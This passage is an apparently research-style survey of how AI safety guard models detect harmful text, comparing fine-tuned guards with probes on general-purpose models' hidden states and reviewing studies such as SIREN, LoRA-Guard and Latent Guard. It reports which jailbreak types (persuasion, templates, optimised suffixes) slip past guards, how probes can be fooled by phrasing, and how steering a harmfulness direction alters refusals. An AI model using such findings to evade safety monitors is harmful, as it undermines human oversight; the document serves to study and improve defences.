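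| Fine-tuning on the direct questions | 65 | 37 | 81 | 55 |
| The event in the prompt | 49 | 34 | 86 | 71 |

Fine-tuning did add facts. The direct scores partly reflect memorisation, because the models had trained on those exact questions. But the base model's score also rose from 12% to 37% on multihop questions, which required combining a fact from fine-tuning with one from pretraining. So it is not literally true that all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining.

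The top row is odd because practice on older questions raised the direct score from 8% to 32% without supplying any of the new facts. Some of the answers must have been guessable, or the cutoff was imprecise. Either way, the base model could have answered some questions correctly but didn't. That part of the gain seems to fit the superficial view better.

A guard could learn a newly coined slur from labelled examples in the same way. But for the multihop-trained model, putting the fact in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning on it. A general-purpose model with an up-to-date list of slurs in its prompt might therefore match the guard without any training.

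### Which lessons spread to new items

A moderator constantly meets text that wasn't in its training data, so memorising labels isn't enough. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) studied when a model can apply what it learns in fine-tuning to items it wasn't trained on. They took a relation the model already knew, such as which continent a place is on, and replaced each answer with a random animal, so that Europe became "crab" and Asia became "zebra". Then they fine-tuned the model on sentences from an imaginary novel in which each place has an emblem, such as the crab for Italy. The model never saw the rule linking continents to animals. They tested whether it would still give the right animal for places left out of training, such as Munich.

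Before the fine-tuning, they measured how easily a linear probe could read the original answer (here, the continent) from the model's hidden states:

pre-linearity = probe accuracy − accuracy of always guessing the most common answer

They did this for 70 relations in 11 models, some base and some instruction-tuned, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Every model learned its training items perfectly. Performance on new items correlated strongly with pre-linearity, at 0.87 to 0.92 across relations within each model. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for the number of answers and training items, how common the names were in pretraining text, and how well the model could recall the original facts. Recall alone was a much weaker predictor. A model could recall which continent a city was on and still fail to extend the new rule to it.

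The models' mistakes fit this too. When a model gave the wrong animal, Mehri and Schütze translated it back into the continent it stood for. The probe's top three predictions included that continent for 21.5% of these errors, compared with 8.8% when they shuffled the wrong answers among the test items. The fine-tuned model seems to have used the same structure that the probe detected.

If "unsafe" works like "crab", guard training can attach the word to any set of texts, but the model will generalize to new texts mainly along distinctions it already represents. This partly supports the rival view, because a model can learn labels that match nothing in its pretraining, though it has to learn them case by case.

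However, these were facts about named things, not judgments about whole messages, and the fine-tuning sets could be as small as 25 items. Training on tens of thousands of labelled conversations might create a distinction that wasn't readable before. The study also compares relations without changing how readable they are, so it doesn't prove that readability causes the spread.

### Adapters against an output head

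We can see what guard training adds by using the same underlying model (the backbone) and varying how much of it the training can change. *LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues, 2024) did this with three instruction-tuned Llama models. It trained them on about 24,700 pairs of requests and replies from BeaverTails, a dataset that crowdworkers had labelled for 14 kinds of harm.

They turned each model into a moderator in three ways. One was simply to ask it whether the exchange described harmful behaviour. Another was to freeze the model and train only a new output head, a single layer that turns the final hidden state into harm scores. This is close to a linear probe, since it can only use distinctions already present in that hidden state. In the full method, they trained the head together with low-rank adapters, which are small additions to the weights inside the model:

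new weights = W + (α/r) AB

W is a frozen matrix of original weights, A and B are thin trainable matrices, r is their shared inner dimension, and α sets the size of the change. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while its adapter has about 262,000 at r = 32, the value used here. Unlike the head, the adapters can change how the model processes the text.

| Model | Method | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 | Area under precision-recall curve |
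|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Prompt only | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.62 | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Output head | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Head and adapters | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Prompt only | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Output head | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Head and adapters | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompt only | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.67 | – |
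| Llama 3.1 8B | Output head | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Head and adapters | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The adapters cut false alarms by half or more. Part of that drop came from a shift in the threshold, because recall also fell in all three models. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold, rose by 0.02 to 0.03. So on this test, changing how the model processes text slightly improved its ability to separate harmful from harmless exchanges.

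Switching from the prompt to the output head raised F1 much more, by 0.12 to 0.21, without changing anything inside the model. The prompted scores understate what the models could do. The 1B model gave no usable verdict for 45% of the items, and the team counted those items as "unsafe". The prompt also put its main question before the text, the order that had produced so many false alarms for Llama 2 in Phute and colleagues' test. Still, the result from the head shows that the frozen hidden states already contained most of what was needed to do well on BeaverTails. Safety training may have put some of it there, since these were chat models.

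It's also unclear whether the adapters learned something about harm or the habits of the BeaverTails labellers. The full method transferred poorly, with an area under the curve of only 0.30 to 0.40 on ToxicChat. On OpenAI's moderation set it scored about 0.86, compared with 0.94 for Llama Guard 3 8B, and flagged around half of the harmless items. Elesedy and colleagues suspect that BeaverTails has a low threshold for labelling content unsafe. They tested the head-only versions only on BeaverTails, so we don't know whether the adapters' advantage would hold on other data.

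### How many examples a guard needs

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, measured how guard models improve with more training data. They trained the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples from WildGuardMix to write its reasoning before giving a verdict. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning in the training examples and was given the correct labels to do so. The table gives F1 on a group of safety benchmarks. For the four training-set sizes from 500 to 5,000 examples, when trained for five passes, each score is an average over four random samples of the training data.

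| Training examples | Passes through the data | Requests | Replies | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.798 | 0.743 | 0.774 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.726 | 0.773 | 0.746 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.779 | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| 2,500 | 5 | 0.840 | 0.812 | 0.828 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.844 | 0.827 | 0.840 |
| Full training set | 5 | 0.846 | 0.836 | 0.841 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.838 | 0.816 | 0.828 |

With 500 examples, the model did slightly worse than with no training. Most of the improvement came between 1,000 and 2,500 examples, and beyond 5,000 there was almost none.

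The last row separates the amount of data from the amount of training. With 32 examples per update, 50 passes over 500 examples update the weights about 780 times, the same as 5 passes over 5,000 examples. The model trained for 50 passes on 500 examples got nearly nine tenths of the improvement that came from increasing the data from 500 to 5,000 examples at 5 passes. So the steep part of the curve seems to come mainly from more updates, not from more information about harm. If guard training taught the model many separate facts about what is harmful, repeating the same 500 examples shouldn't have worked nearly so well.

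The amount that training adds also depends on the task. On these benchmarks, guard training on labels alone didn't improve the F1 score of Gemma 3 4B, another instruction-tuned model, on requests (0.817 before, 0.808 after), but it raised the model's score on replies from 0.588 to 0.806. We can't tell from F1 scores whether the original model misjudged the replies or just misunderstood which part of the exchange to judge.

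Applying an unfamiliar policy looks more like a real skill. One of Sreedhar and colleagues' tests, CoSA, uses policies that can contradict ordinary safety rules, such as allowing slurs in a game. Training Llama 3.1 8B on labels alone barely changed its CoSA score (from 0.822 to 0.818), while training on the full set with reasoning raised it to 0.882. Reasoning matters much less on standard benchmarks. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 127,465 examples with and without reasoning, and got average F1 scores of 81.35 and 81.42 respectively.

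In *Libra* (2025), which covers guards for Chinese text, accuracy kept improving as the developers added real-world prompts, instead of leveling off early. Earlier training on synthetic safety data helped most when real prompts were scarce. With the fewest real prompts, accuracy was 82.5% with this earlier training and 67.5% without it.

*Case as Judge* (2026) shows an even longer climb without any training. Its method retrieves past moderation decisions to guide each new one. As the library grew from 1,000 to 40,000 cases, macro-F1 rose from 64.0 to 83.8. Variety also mattered, since the score dropped to 69.5 when near-duplicates made up three quarters of a 40,000-case library. The labelled cases must be supplying information that the model lacks, probably about where the boundaries between these particular labels fall. The model can use this information without having it in its weights,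 but a few hundred repeated examples wouldn't cover it.

### Llama Guard and its backbone

The original Llama Guard paper directly compares the guard with its base model, Llama 2. Inan and colleagues prompted both models with ToxicChat's policy. Llama Guard scored 0.626 (area under the precision-recall curve), but Llama 2 scored zero only because its output was malformed.

They then fine-tuned both models on ToxicChat's own training data, which removes the problem of format. Llama Guard did about as well with 20% of the data as Llama 2 did with all of it, and it did better when both had the same amount. The full training half has about 5,000 items, so Llama Guard's earlier training, on roughly 10,500 examples under a different policy, had replaced about 4,000 of them. If formatting is as quick to learn here as in Raghavendra and colleagues' tasks, learning to answer "safe" or "unsafe" probably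 takes fewer examples than that. The earlier training had apparently given Llama Guard either new knowledge about harm or better access to what Llama 2 had already learned, and this helped under a new policy.

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence for better access. It uses the chat version of Llama 2 7B as a moderator without training it or asking it for a verdict. The method pairs each request with the reply "Sure" and calculates the gradient, meaning how each weight would have to change to make that reply more likely. For harmful requests, certain parts of the gradient point in similar directions. The method finds those parts using two harmful and two harmless requests, then scores a new request by how closely its gradient matches the harmful pattern.

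On ToxicChat, Llama 2's chat model had an F1 of 0.373 when Xie and colleagues asked it for a verdict and 0.707 when they used its gradients, compared with 0.517 for Llama Guard. The gradient method also had a larger area under the precision-recall curve than Llama Guard, 0.755 to 0.635. So a Llama 2 model with no moderation training contained a better signal of harm than Llama Guard's verdicts provided. But the chat model had learned to refuse harmful requests, and a gradient towards "Sure" may largely measure how strongly it resists complying. The signal could therefore come from instruction tuning and be missing from the base model that Llama Guard started from.

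### Small models that start from chance

The largest gains from guard training appear in models too small to moderate by prompting. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained two 400-million-parameter models on 29,095 labelled requests from the Aegis 2.0 dataset. Before training, the models had balanced accuracies of 51.5% and 48.0%, where guessing scores 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentages of harmful and harmless requests classified correctly. After training, they scored between 78% and 85%, depending on the training method. Ministral 3, an instruction-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, scored 77% to 79% from a prompt.

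Every model in *SecureBreak* (2026) also classified replies more accurately after fine-tuning. In *ExpGuard*, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard trained on specialist harms beat larger systems on those harms.

On other datasets, however, Alderete and colleagues' small guards often did worse than the prompted model, Ministral. They flagged 27% to 66% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench that sound harmful, compared with 2% to 3% for Ministral. A different threshold wouldn't have fixed this, because outside Aegis the guards were also worse at ranking harmful requests above harmless ones. Of the four that produced a score for ranking, three beat Ministral on Aegis, but all four did worse on the three other safety datasets. The guards had learned from Aegis's labels how that dataset separates harmful from harmless requests, and much of what they learned didn't carry over. Ministral is 20 times larger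 and may have seen these datasets in pretraining, so the gap can't be attributed to the training method alone.

The content of the training examples also affected what the small models learned. In one version, each label came with a one-sentence reason written by Ministral. The guard gave its verdict before the reason, so writing the reason couldn't help it decide. Yet accuracy on Aegis rose from 78.7% to 82.7%, and false alarms on OR-Bench fell from 66% to 29%. Replacing the reasons with a fixed sentence of the same length gave no improvement on Aegis. The guard seems to have gained some of the larger model's understanding from the reasons, which is good evidence that fine-tuning can add skill to a small model. The gain may be somewhat overstated, since a lower learning rate would have given the labels-only version another 1.7 points.

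### A test that could separate the two views

Sreedhar and colleagues' curve levels off quickly, which is what we'd expect whether training draws out a distinction the model already has or teaches it an easy skill from scratch. An easy skill also takes few examples to learn. The size of the gain doesn't settle which is happening either, because a model can go from chance to 80% by learning to use information that was already in its hidden states.

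A better test would start from a base model and use the same labels twice, once to train a linear probe on its frozen hidden states and once to fine-tune the whole model. The probe and the fine-tuned model would then rank items from other datasets, including kinds of harm absent from the training labels. If the fine-tuned model ranks them clearly better, fine-tuning has added something that the probe couldn't find. If the two do equally well, fine-tuning mostly taught the model to use what it already had. Elesedy and colleagues made nearly this comparison in an ablation, but with chat models and only on the dataset that supplied the labels.

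Varying the pretraining is another way to test whether fine-tuning supplies the distinction. If it does, models with different pretraining should perform equally well after fine-tuning on the same labels. Longpre and colleagues' models nearly did on ToxiGen, but not on the harder items in DynaHate.

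## Whether harm can be read from a general-purpose model's internal states

Guard training may create the distinction between harmful and harmless text, or the model's hidden states may already contain it. These two explanations predict different results for a classifier that reads the hidden states of an unmodified general-purpose model.

The usual tool for this is a linear probe. Researchers run labelled texts through the model without changing its weights and record the hidden state h for each text, which is a list of up to several thousand numbers. They then fit a weight for each number, plus a constant b:

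probability of harm = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Suppose h had only two numbers and the fitted values were w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A text with h = (1.5, 0.5) scores 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which converts to a probability of 0.82. A text with h = (0.2, 0.8) scores −1.4, which converts to a probability of 0.20. A probe like this can only weigh and add numbers that the model has already computed. A more powerful classifier could work out part of the distinction itself, so its success is weaker evidence that the model had already computed it.

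### SIREN

Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, built a moderator called SIREN from many such probes. It works as follows:

1. The frozen model reads a text. SIREN records what each layer computes for every token and averages it over the whole text.
2. For each layer, SIREN fits a linear probe on labelled examples, with a penalty on the total size of the weights. The penalty pushes most weights to zero.
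3. SIREN keeps only the numbers with the largest weights, which the paper calls safety neurons. It takes them in order of size until their share of the layer's total weight passes a set fraction. If the shares are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 and the fraction is 0.7, it keeps the first two.
4. Each layer gets a weight based on its probe's F1 score on held-out data: (F1 − lowest F1) / (highest F1 − lowest F1). The best layer gets 1 and the worst gets 0.
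5. SIREN joins the weighted neurons from all layers into one long list and trains a small neural network on it to give the verdict.

For Qwen3-4B, SIREN has 14 million trained parameters, whereas fine-tuning the whole model as a guard would adjust 4 billion. It also needs few neurons. On Llama-3.2-1B, its F1 was 84.0 with 571 of the 32,706 available neurons and 85.8 with 4,214.

Jiao and colleagues compared SIREN with Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3, guards built from the same models as SIREN. The table gives macro-F1, averaged over seven benchmarks of harmful requests and replies.

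| General-purpose model | SIREN on that model | Guard made from it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 85.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 | 77.0 |

SIREN scores higher in every pair, but it had a large advantage. It was trained on 236,528 examples from the training sets of the same seven benchmarks, so it had learned from each benchmark's definition of harm, whereas Llama Guard had learned Meta's policy.

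Training on examples from a benchmark can affect these comparisons. SIREN's training data include 1,344 of the 1,680 prompts (80%) in the OpenAI moderation set, and SIREN beats the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard by 12.9 points on that benchmark. Without it, SIREN's average lead over Qwen3Guard shrinks from 3.3 points to 1.7, and Qwen3Guard is ahead on two of the six remaining benchmarks. SIREN's average lead over the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 stays above 9 points.

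SIREN's final step isn't linear. On Qwen3-4B, the best single-layer probes reach an F1 of about 79, about 4 points below the guard. These probes use the middle layers, and the last layer does worse. The remaining 8 points of SIREN's score come from combining layers and from a network with two or three hidden layers, which can learn a good deal from 236,528 labels. Linear probes can therefore recover much of the distinction between harmful and harmless text, but SIREN needs more than linear probing to outperform the guards.

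The same caution applies to *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026), which trained a six-layer network on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The network reached F1 scores of 99.1 on the undisguised prompts in WildJailbreak, 82.7 on BeaverTails and 83.5 on Aegis 2.0. They conclude that Llama stores safety information in linearly separable form, but a six-layer network can't show that. For each score, they also trained and tested the network on the same dataset.

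### Whether SIREN's models were base models

Jiao and colleagues call their models general-purpose without saying whether they are base or instruction-tuned. The model card *SIREN Qwen3 4B* lists the backbone as Qwen3-4B, the instruction-tuned version, since Alibaba releases the base model as Qwen3-4B-Base. The Llama names lack the "Instruct" that Meta adds for its tuned models, so taken literally they refer to base models. That would be consistent with Llama Guard 3, which Meta also built from a base model.

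If that's right, SIREN detected harm about as well from a base Llama as from a tuned Qwen, which would be good evidence for the common-sense explanation. Jiao and colleagues suggest that models learn general features of harm from varied pretraining text, but they call this speculation. They didn't compare any model before and after instruction tuning.

### Distance from a typical harmful prompt

A simpler classifier leaves less room for the suspicion that the classifier did the learning. Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, present one that earlier went by the name Latent Prototype Moderator. It takes the model's hidden state at the last token of each training prompt and averages these separately for harmful and harmless prompts. The two averages, called prototypes, stand for a typical harmful prompt and a typical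 harmless one. A new prompt gets the label of the closer prototype, measured by Mahalanobis distance:

d(h, μ) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here h is the new prompt's hidden state, μ is a prototype, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies across prompts and which numbers vary together. Dividing by Σ gives less weight to differences that are common among prompts. Suppose one number has a standard deviation of 3, another has one of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. A prompt that differs from the prototype only by 3 on the first number is at a distance of 1, while the same difference on the second number gives a distance of 3.

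Both prototypes share Σ, so the boundary between them is flat, and each layer's classifier amounts to a linear probe. The full method sums the results from several layers, using fitted weights. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that using only the last layer lowered F1 by 0.6 to 3.4 points, so most of the result doesn't depend on combining layers.

The method was fitted on the WildGuardMix training set and tested on eight benchmarks of harmful prompts. Across four instruction-tuned models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, its average score ranged from 86.0 with Qwen3 to 90.2 with OLMo 2. WildGuard averaged 88.9, Granite Guardian averaged 85.6, and Llama Guard 3 averaged 79.6. The comparison with WildGuard is fairer than SIREN's with Llama Guard because WildGuard's developers also made WildGuardMix, so the labels come from the same source. OLMo 2's score may still overstate the method's performance,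 since the model's instruction tuning could have included some of the same safety prompts, as its successor's did.

The method also needs few labels. With 1,000 prompts instead of the full training set, F1 fell by about 2 to 3 points, and with 100 prompts by about 5 to 8. A hundred prompts can't teach a classifier much about drugs, weapons and fraud, so most of the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts must already have been present in the model's internal states.

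The errors varied by topic. On WildGuardMix, the method misclassified the same 24% of prompts about stereotypes and discrimination with all four models, and the same 19% of those with sexual content. No prompt about violence, cyberattacks or hate speech was misclassified with all four. Chrabąszcz and colleagues point out that people also disagree about many of the subtle cases.

### Base models give a weaker signal

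Chrabąszcz and colleagues ran the same test on base models, which helps show whether the signal comes from pretraining or instruction tuning. The table gives F1 for each base model and its instruction-tuned version on WildGuardMix, on XSTest, and averaged over all eight benchmarks. More than half of XSTest's prompts are harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

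| Model | WildGuardMix: base | WildGuardMix: tuned | XSTest: base | XSTest: tuned | Average: base | Average: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.6 | 88.0 | 76.3 | 97.4 | 78.3 | 88.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 83.4 | 87.6 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 77.6 | 87.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 84.7 | 88.5 | 82.7 | 96.9 | 80.0 | 90.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.3 | 86.2 | 81.0 | 92.2 | 81.8 | 86.0 |

The base models trail the tuned ones by at most 5.5 points on new prompts from the dataset that supplied the labels, but by 11 to 25 points on XSTest. A classifier on a base model can separate harmful from harmless prompts, but it seems to rely more on alarming words than one on a tuned model does. It also raises more false alarms on ordinary prompts. Across seven sets of prompts such as coding questions and mathematics problems, the classifier flagged an average of 7% with the base Llama and under 1% with the tuned one.

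The averages overstate how well the base models do. Two of the eight benchmarks contain only harmful prompts and a third is 90% harmful, so a moderator that flagged everything would average 70.8. Against that baseline, a rise from about 80 to 90 is large. In OLMo 2, nearly all of the rise came from supervised fine-tuning, which took the average from 80.0 to 89.6. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning added only 0.6.

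OLMo 2's average score rose from 54 after 1 billion tokens of pretraining to 72 after 40 billion, then by only about 6 more points over the next 5 trillion. The early rise is hard to interpret, because a score of 72 is barely above what flagging everything would achieve. The slow growth afterwards suggests that more raw text wouldn't have closed the gap with the tuned version.

This is evidence for the rival explanation, at least for instruction tuning, because tuning makes harm easier to read from the hidden states, especially on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. But the gap may have another cause. By the last token of a prompt, an assistant model must have computed how to respond, whereas a base model is only predicting how the text continues, so its last hidden state may carry less information about harm. Averaging over all tokens, as SIREN does, might suit base models better. Chrabąszcz and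 colleagues report that comparison only for tuned models, where averaging did worse.

### The first word of the reply

A tuned model's last hidden state may also carry the model's readiness to refuse, which is distinct from harm. An earlier paper, *Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024), used this readiness deliberately. Its method builds on the observation that an assistant's refusals tend to begin with words like "Sorry", and that such words become more probable after a toxic prompt even when the assistant goes on to answer it.

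They first asked the chat version of Llama 2 7B for 100 replies to each of 200 prompts and counted the refusals. With the best cut-off, the count classified 80.5% of the prompts correctly. The model's score for "Sorry" as the first token, which can be read without generating a reply, classified 81.0% correctly.

The full method, MULI, uses every token in the vocabulary. For each token, it takes the probability p that the reply starts with that token, converts it to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and rescales the result. It then fits a weighted sum of these values, using the same kind of penalty as SIREN so that most tokens get almost no weight. The language model computes the probabilities directly from its final hidden state, so MULI is in effect another probe of that state.

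On ToxicChat, MULI had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.913, compared with 0.701 for the original Llama Guard. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, MULI caught 42.5% of the toxic prompts, while Llama Guard caught 5.3%. The second comparison is less reliable, because 0.1% of ToxicChat's 4,721 benign test prompts is fewer than five, so a few unusual prompts could change the threshold a lot. MULI had also been trained on ToxicChat. When Hu and colleagues tested it on OpenAI's moderation set without retraining, its lead in area under the curve was only about 0.01, though it still caught more toxic prompts at a 0.1% false-alarm rate (24.9% versus 14.6%).

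MULI worked better on models that were harder to jailbreak, as one would expect if it mainly detects a model's tendency to refuse. But it still scored 0.635 on GPT-2, a small base model that predates refusal training, compared with about 0.07 for random guessing. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.631 on the same test, though unlike MULI, it hadn't been trained on ToxicChat.

### Harmfulness and refusal

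A tuned model usually refuses harmful requests, so a probe meant to detect harm could be detecting refusal instead. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) distinguishes the two in three instruction-tuned models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B) by examining harmful requests that the models answered and harmless ones that they refused.

They compared hidden states at two positions in the input, the last token of the user's request and the end of the fixed markers that follow it to signal the start of the assistant's reply. At each position, they computed one average for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which average was closer to the prompts the model handled wrongly, which were harmful requests it answered and harmless requests it refused.

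At the end of the request, the models' internal states grouped prompts by harmfulness, and a harmful request that the model went on to answer was still represented like other harmful requests. At the end of the markers after it, the states grouped prompts by whether the model was about to answer or refuse, so the same request was now represented like the harmless ones that the model answered. The markers also affected the models' behaviour. When Zhao and colleagues removed them, Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96% to 59%.

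The team turned the signal at the end of the request into a moderator, Latent Guard. At each layer, it compares a new prompt's hidden state h with the two averages using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

harm score = average over layers of [cos(h, harmful average) − cos(h, harmless average)]

Latent Guard flags a prompt if the score is above zero. It needs only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to compute the averages. The table compares Latent Guard's accuracy with that of Llama Guard 3 8B on prompts that each model had handled wrongly.

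| Prompts | Llama 2: Llama Guard 3 | Llama 2: Latent Guard | Llama 3: Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3: Latent Guard | Qwen2: Llama Guard 3 | Qwen2: Latent Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks with an optimised suffix | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 91.0 | 97.8 | 100.0 |
| Jailbreaks by persuasion | 0.0 | 41.6 | 6.8 | 65.0 | 17.8 | 75.0 |
| Jailbreaks with a template | 76.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 91.4 | 53.5 |
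| Harmful requests the model answered | 45.5 | 93.9 | 37.3 | 59.3 | 59.4 | 54.6 |
| Harmless requests the model refused | 84.4 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 78.5 | 50.0 | 91.6 |

Latent Guard did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. But the prompts were selected because an assistant had failed on them, so we can't tell from the table how well Latent Guard would do in everyday moderation. Persuasion was the hardest jailbreak for both systems. It sometimes lowered the harm score, while the other jailbreaks mostly suppressed refusal and left the harm score high.

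So a tuned model carries a signal of harm that is distinct from its decision to refuse. This makes it less likely that probes on tuned models detect only refusals, though methods that read a later position, such as MULI, may still do so. All three models had been through safety training, so the result doesn't show whether the harm signal existed before that training.

### When a probe learns the wording

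Probes can score very well without detecting harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes as several earlier studies had, on harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless prompts from another. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes took as input the last token's hidden state in the last layer of seven instruction-tuned models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

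On new prompts from the datasets they were trained on, the probes were between 98.8% and 100% accurate. But they caught only 0% to 31% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43% of those in AdvBench, two datasets they hadn't seen. Guessing would have caught half. The probes had probably learned to tell questions from commands, because the harmful training prompts were mostly questions, while the harmless ones, from Alpaca, were largely commands, like the prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench.

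Wang and colleagues ran several controls to find out what the probes had learned. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, scored 84% to 100% accuracy on the original datasets, with most results above 95%. That test therefore hardly required the hidden states.

In another control, GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in each prompt with innocent ones and left the rest of the sentence unchanged, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless prompts. The table shows the accuracy of probes trained on Alpaca and the dataset in each row.

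| Model | Dataset | Original (harmful) | Words replaced (harmless) | Also reworded (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

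The phrasing clearly influenced these probes more than the mention of a bomb. They also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless questions, so alarming words triggered them too. Switching to an earlier layer didn't help much, and neither did using a small neural network as the classifier. Probes on base models did about as badly on AdvBench as probes on tuned ones, catching 33% to 47% of prompts compared with 34% to 43%.

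This seriously weakens near-perfect probe accuracy as evidence that a model represents harm. Khatri and colleagues' 99.1 on WildJailbreak could also come from phrasing. But the experiments only show what the probes learned from training sets in which phrasing alone was enough to classify nearly every prompt correctly. The hidden states could still contain a better signal of harm. Training a probe on the original prompts and the "bread" versions together would test this directly, because phrasing would no longer reveal the label. Wang and colleagues didn't do this. They did plot the hidden states along the two largest sources of variation and found that the original and altered prompts overlapped, but such a plot can easily leave out a smaller source that tracks harm.

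In their last experiment, Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether each prompt was harmful. The models were right on 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harm and that the probes fail to make use of this understanding. They didn't give the models the "bread" prompts, so we don't know whether the models would have passed the test that the probes failed.

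### Better training data for the probe

If the training data caused the collapse, better data should prevent it. The results of Wang et al. and Chrabąszcz et al. can be roughly compared because both used the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and tested on HarmBench. All the prompts in HarmBench are harmful, so an F1 score converts directly into the share of prompts a classifier caught.

| Study | Training data for the classifier | HarmBench prompts caught |
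|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions | 7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Alpaca and BeaverTails | 29% |
| Chrabąszcz and colleagues | ToxicChat | 62% |
| Chrabąszcz and colleagues | Aegis | 83% |
| Chrabąszcz and colleagues | WildGuardMix | 99% |

In the last three rows, the harmful and harmless examples come from the same collection, so a classifier can't succeed just by recognising the source. WildGuardMix also includes disguised harmful prompts and harmless prompts written in the same style. The two studies used different classifiers, and WildGuardMix may resemble HarmBench more than the other datasets do, so the training data can't explain the whole difference. Still, classifiers using the same model's hidden states ranged from near-total failure to near-total success, and the failures came from the training sets with the most obvious shortcut.

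Jiao and colleagues also tested SIREN on Think, a benchmark that wasn't part of its training. Qwen3Guard's developers built Think by giving harmful prompts to three reasoning models and having annotators mark where the models' written reasoning became unsafe. SIREN beat the guards on the output of all three. With Llama-3.1-8B, it led by an average of 11.2 F1 points, and the smallest Llama Guard 3 did no better than chance.

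SIREN can also monitor a text as a model writes it by averaging the hidden states up to the current token. It wasn't trained to do this, but it caught more of the unsafe reasoning than a version of Qwen3Guard that was. That comparison covered only unsafe examples, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

These results only partly address Wang and colleagues' concern about surface cues. SIREN's seven training sets are much more varied than a pair of small datasets, and it clearly learned something that carries over to a new kind of text. But Think doesn't include harmless texts worded like harmful ones, which are the texts the simpler probes failed on. XSTest comes closer to testing this. The prototype method scored 92 to 97 on it with tuned models but only 71 to 83 with base models, so the concern remains for base models.

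### Present in the model and used by the model

Even a perfect probe would show only that information about harm is present in the model's internal states. The model could compute something that tracks harm as a by-product and never use it to reach a verdict. To find out whether the model uses this information, researchers have to alter it inside the model and see whether the verdict changes.

Zhao and colleagues did this by adding a "harmfulness direction", the difference between the average hidden states of harmful and harmless requests, to the model's hidden states. This made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, though the effect was much weaker in the other two models. The extra refusals don't prove that the model now treats the requests as harmful, since the change might just trigger the word "Sorry".

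They therefore followed requests such as "how to kill the lights in my room?" with a question about whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". A model that judged the request harmful would answer "Certainly", while a model that was refusing would answer "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests made the model answer "No". So tuned models use this signal when they judge harm. For base models, the closest evidence is Kissane and colleagues' steering of refusals, which didn't separate refusal from harm.

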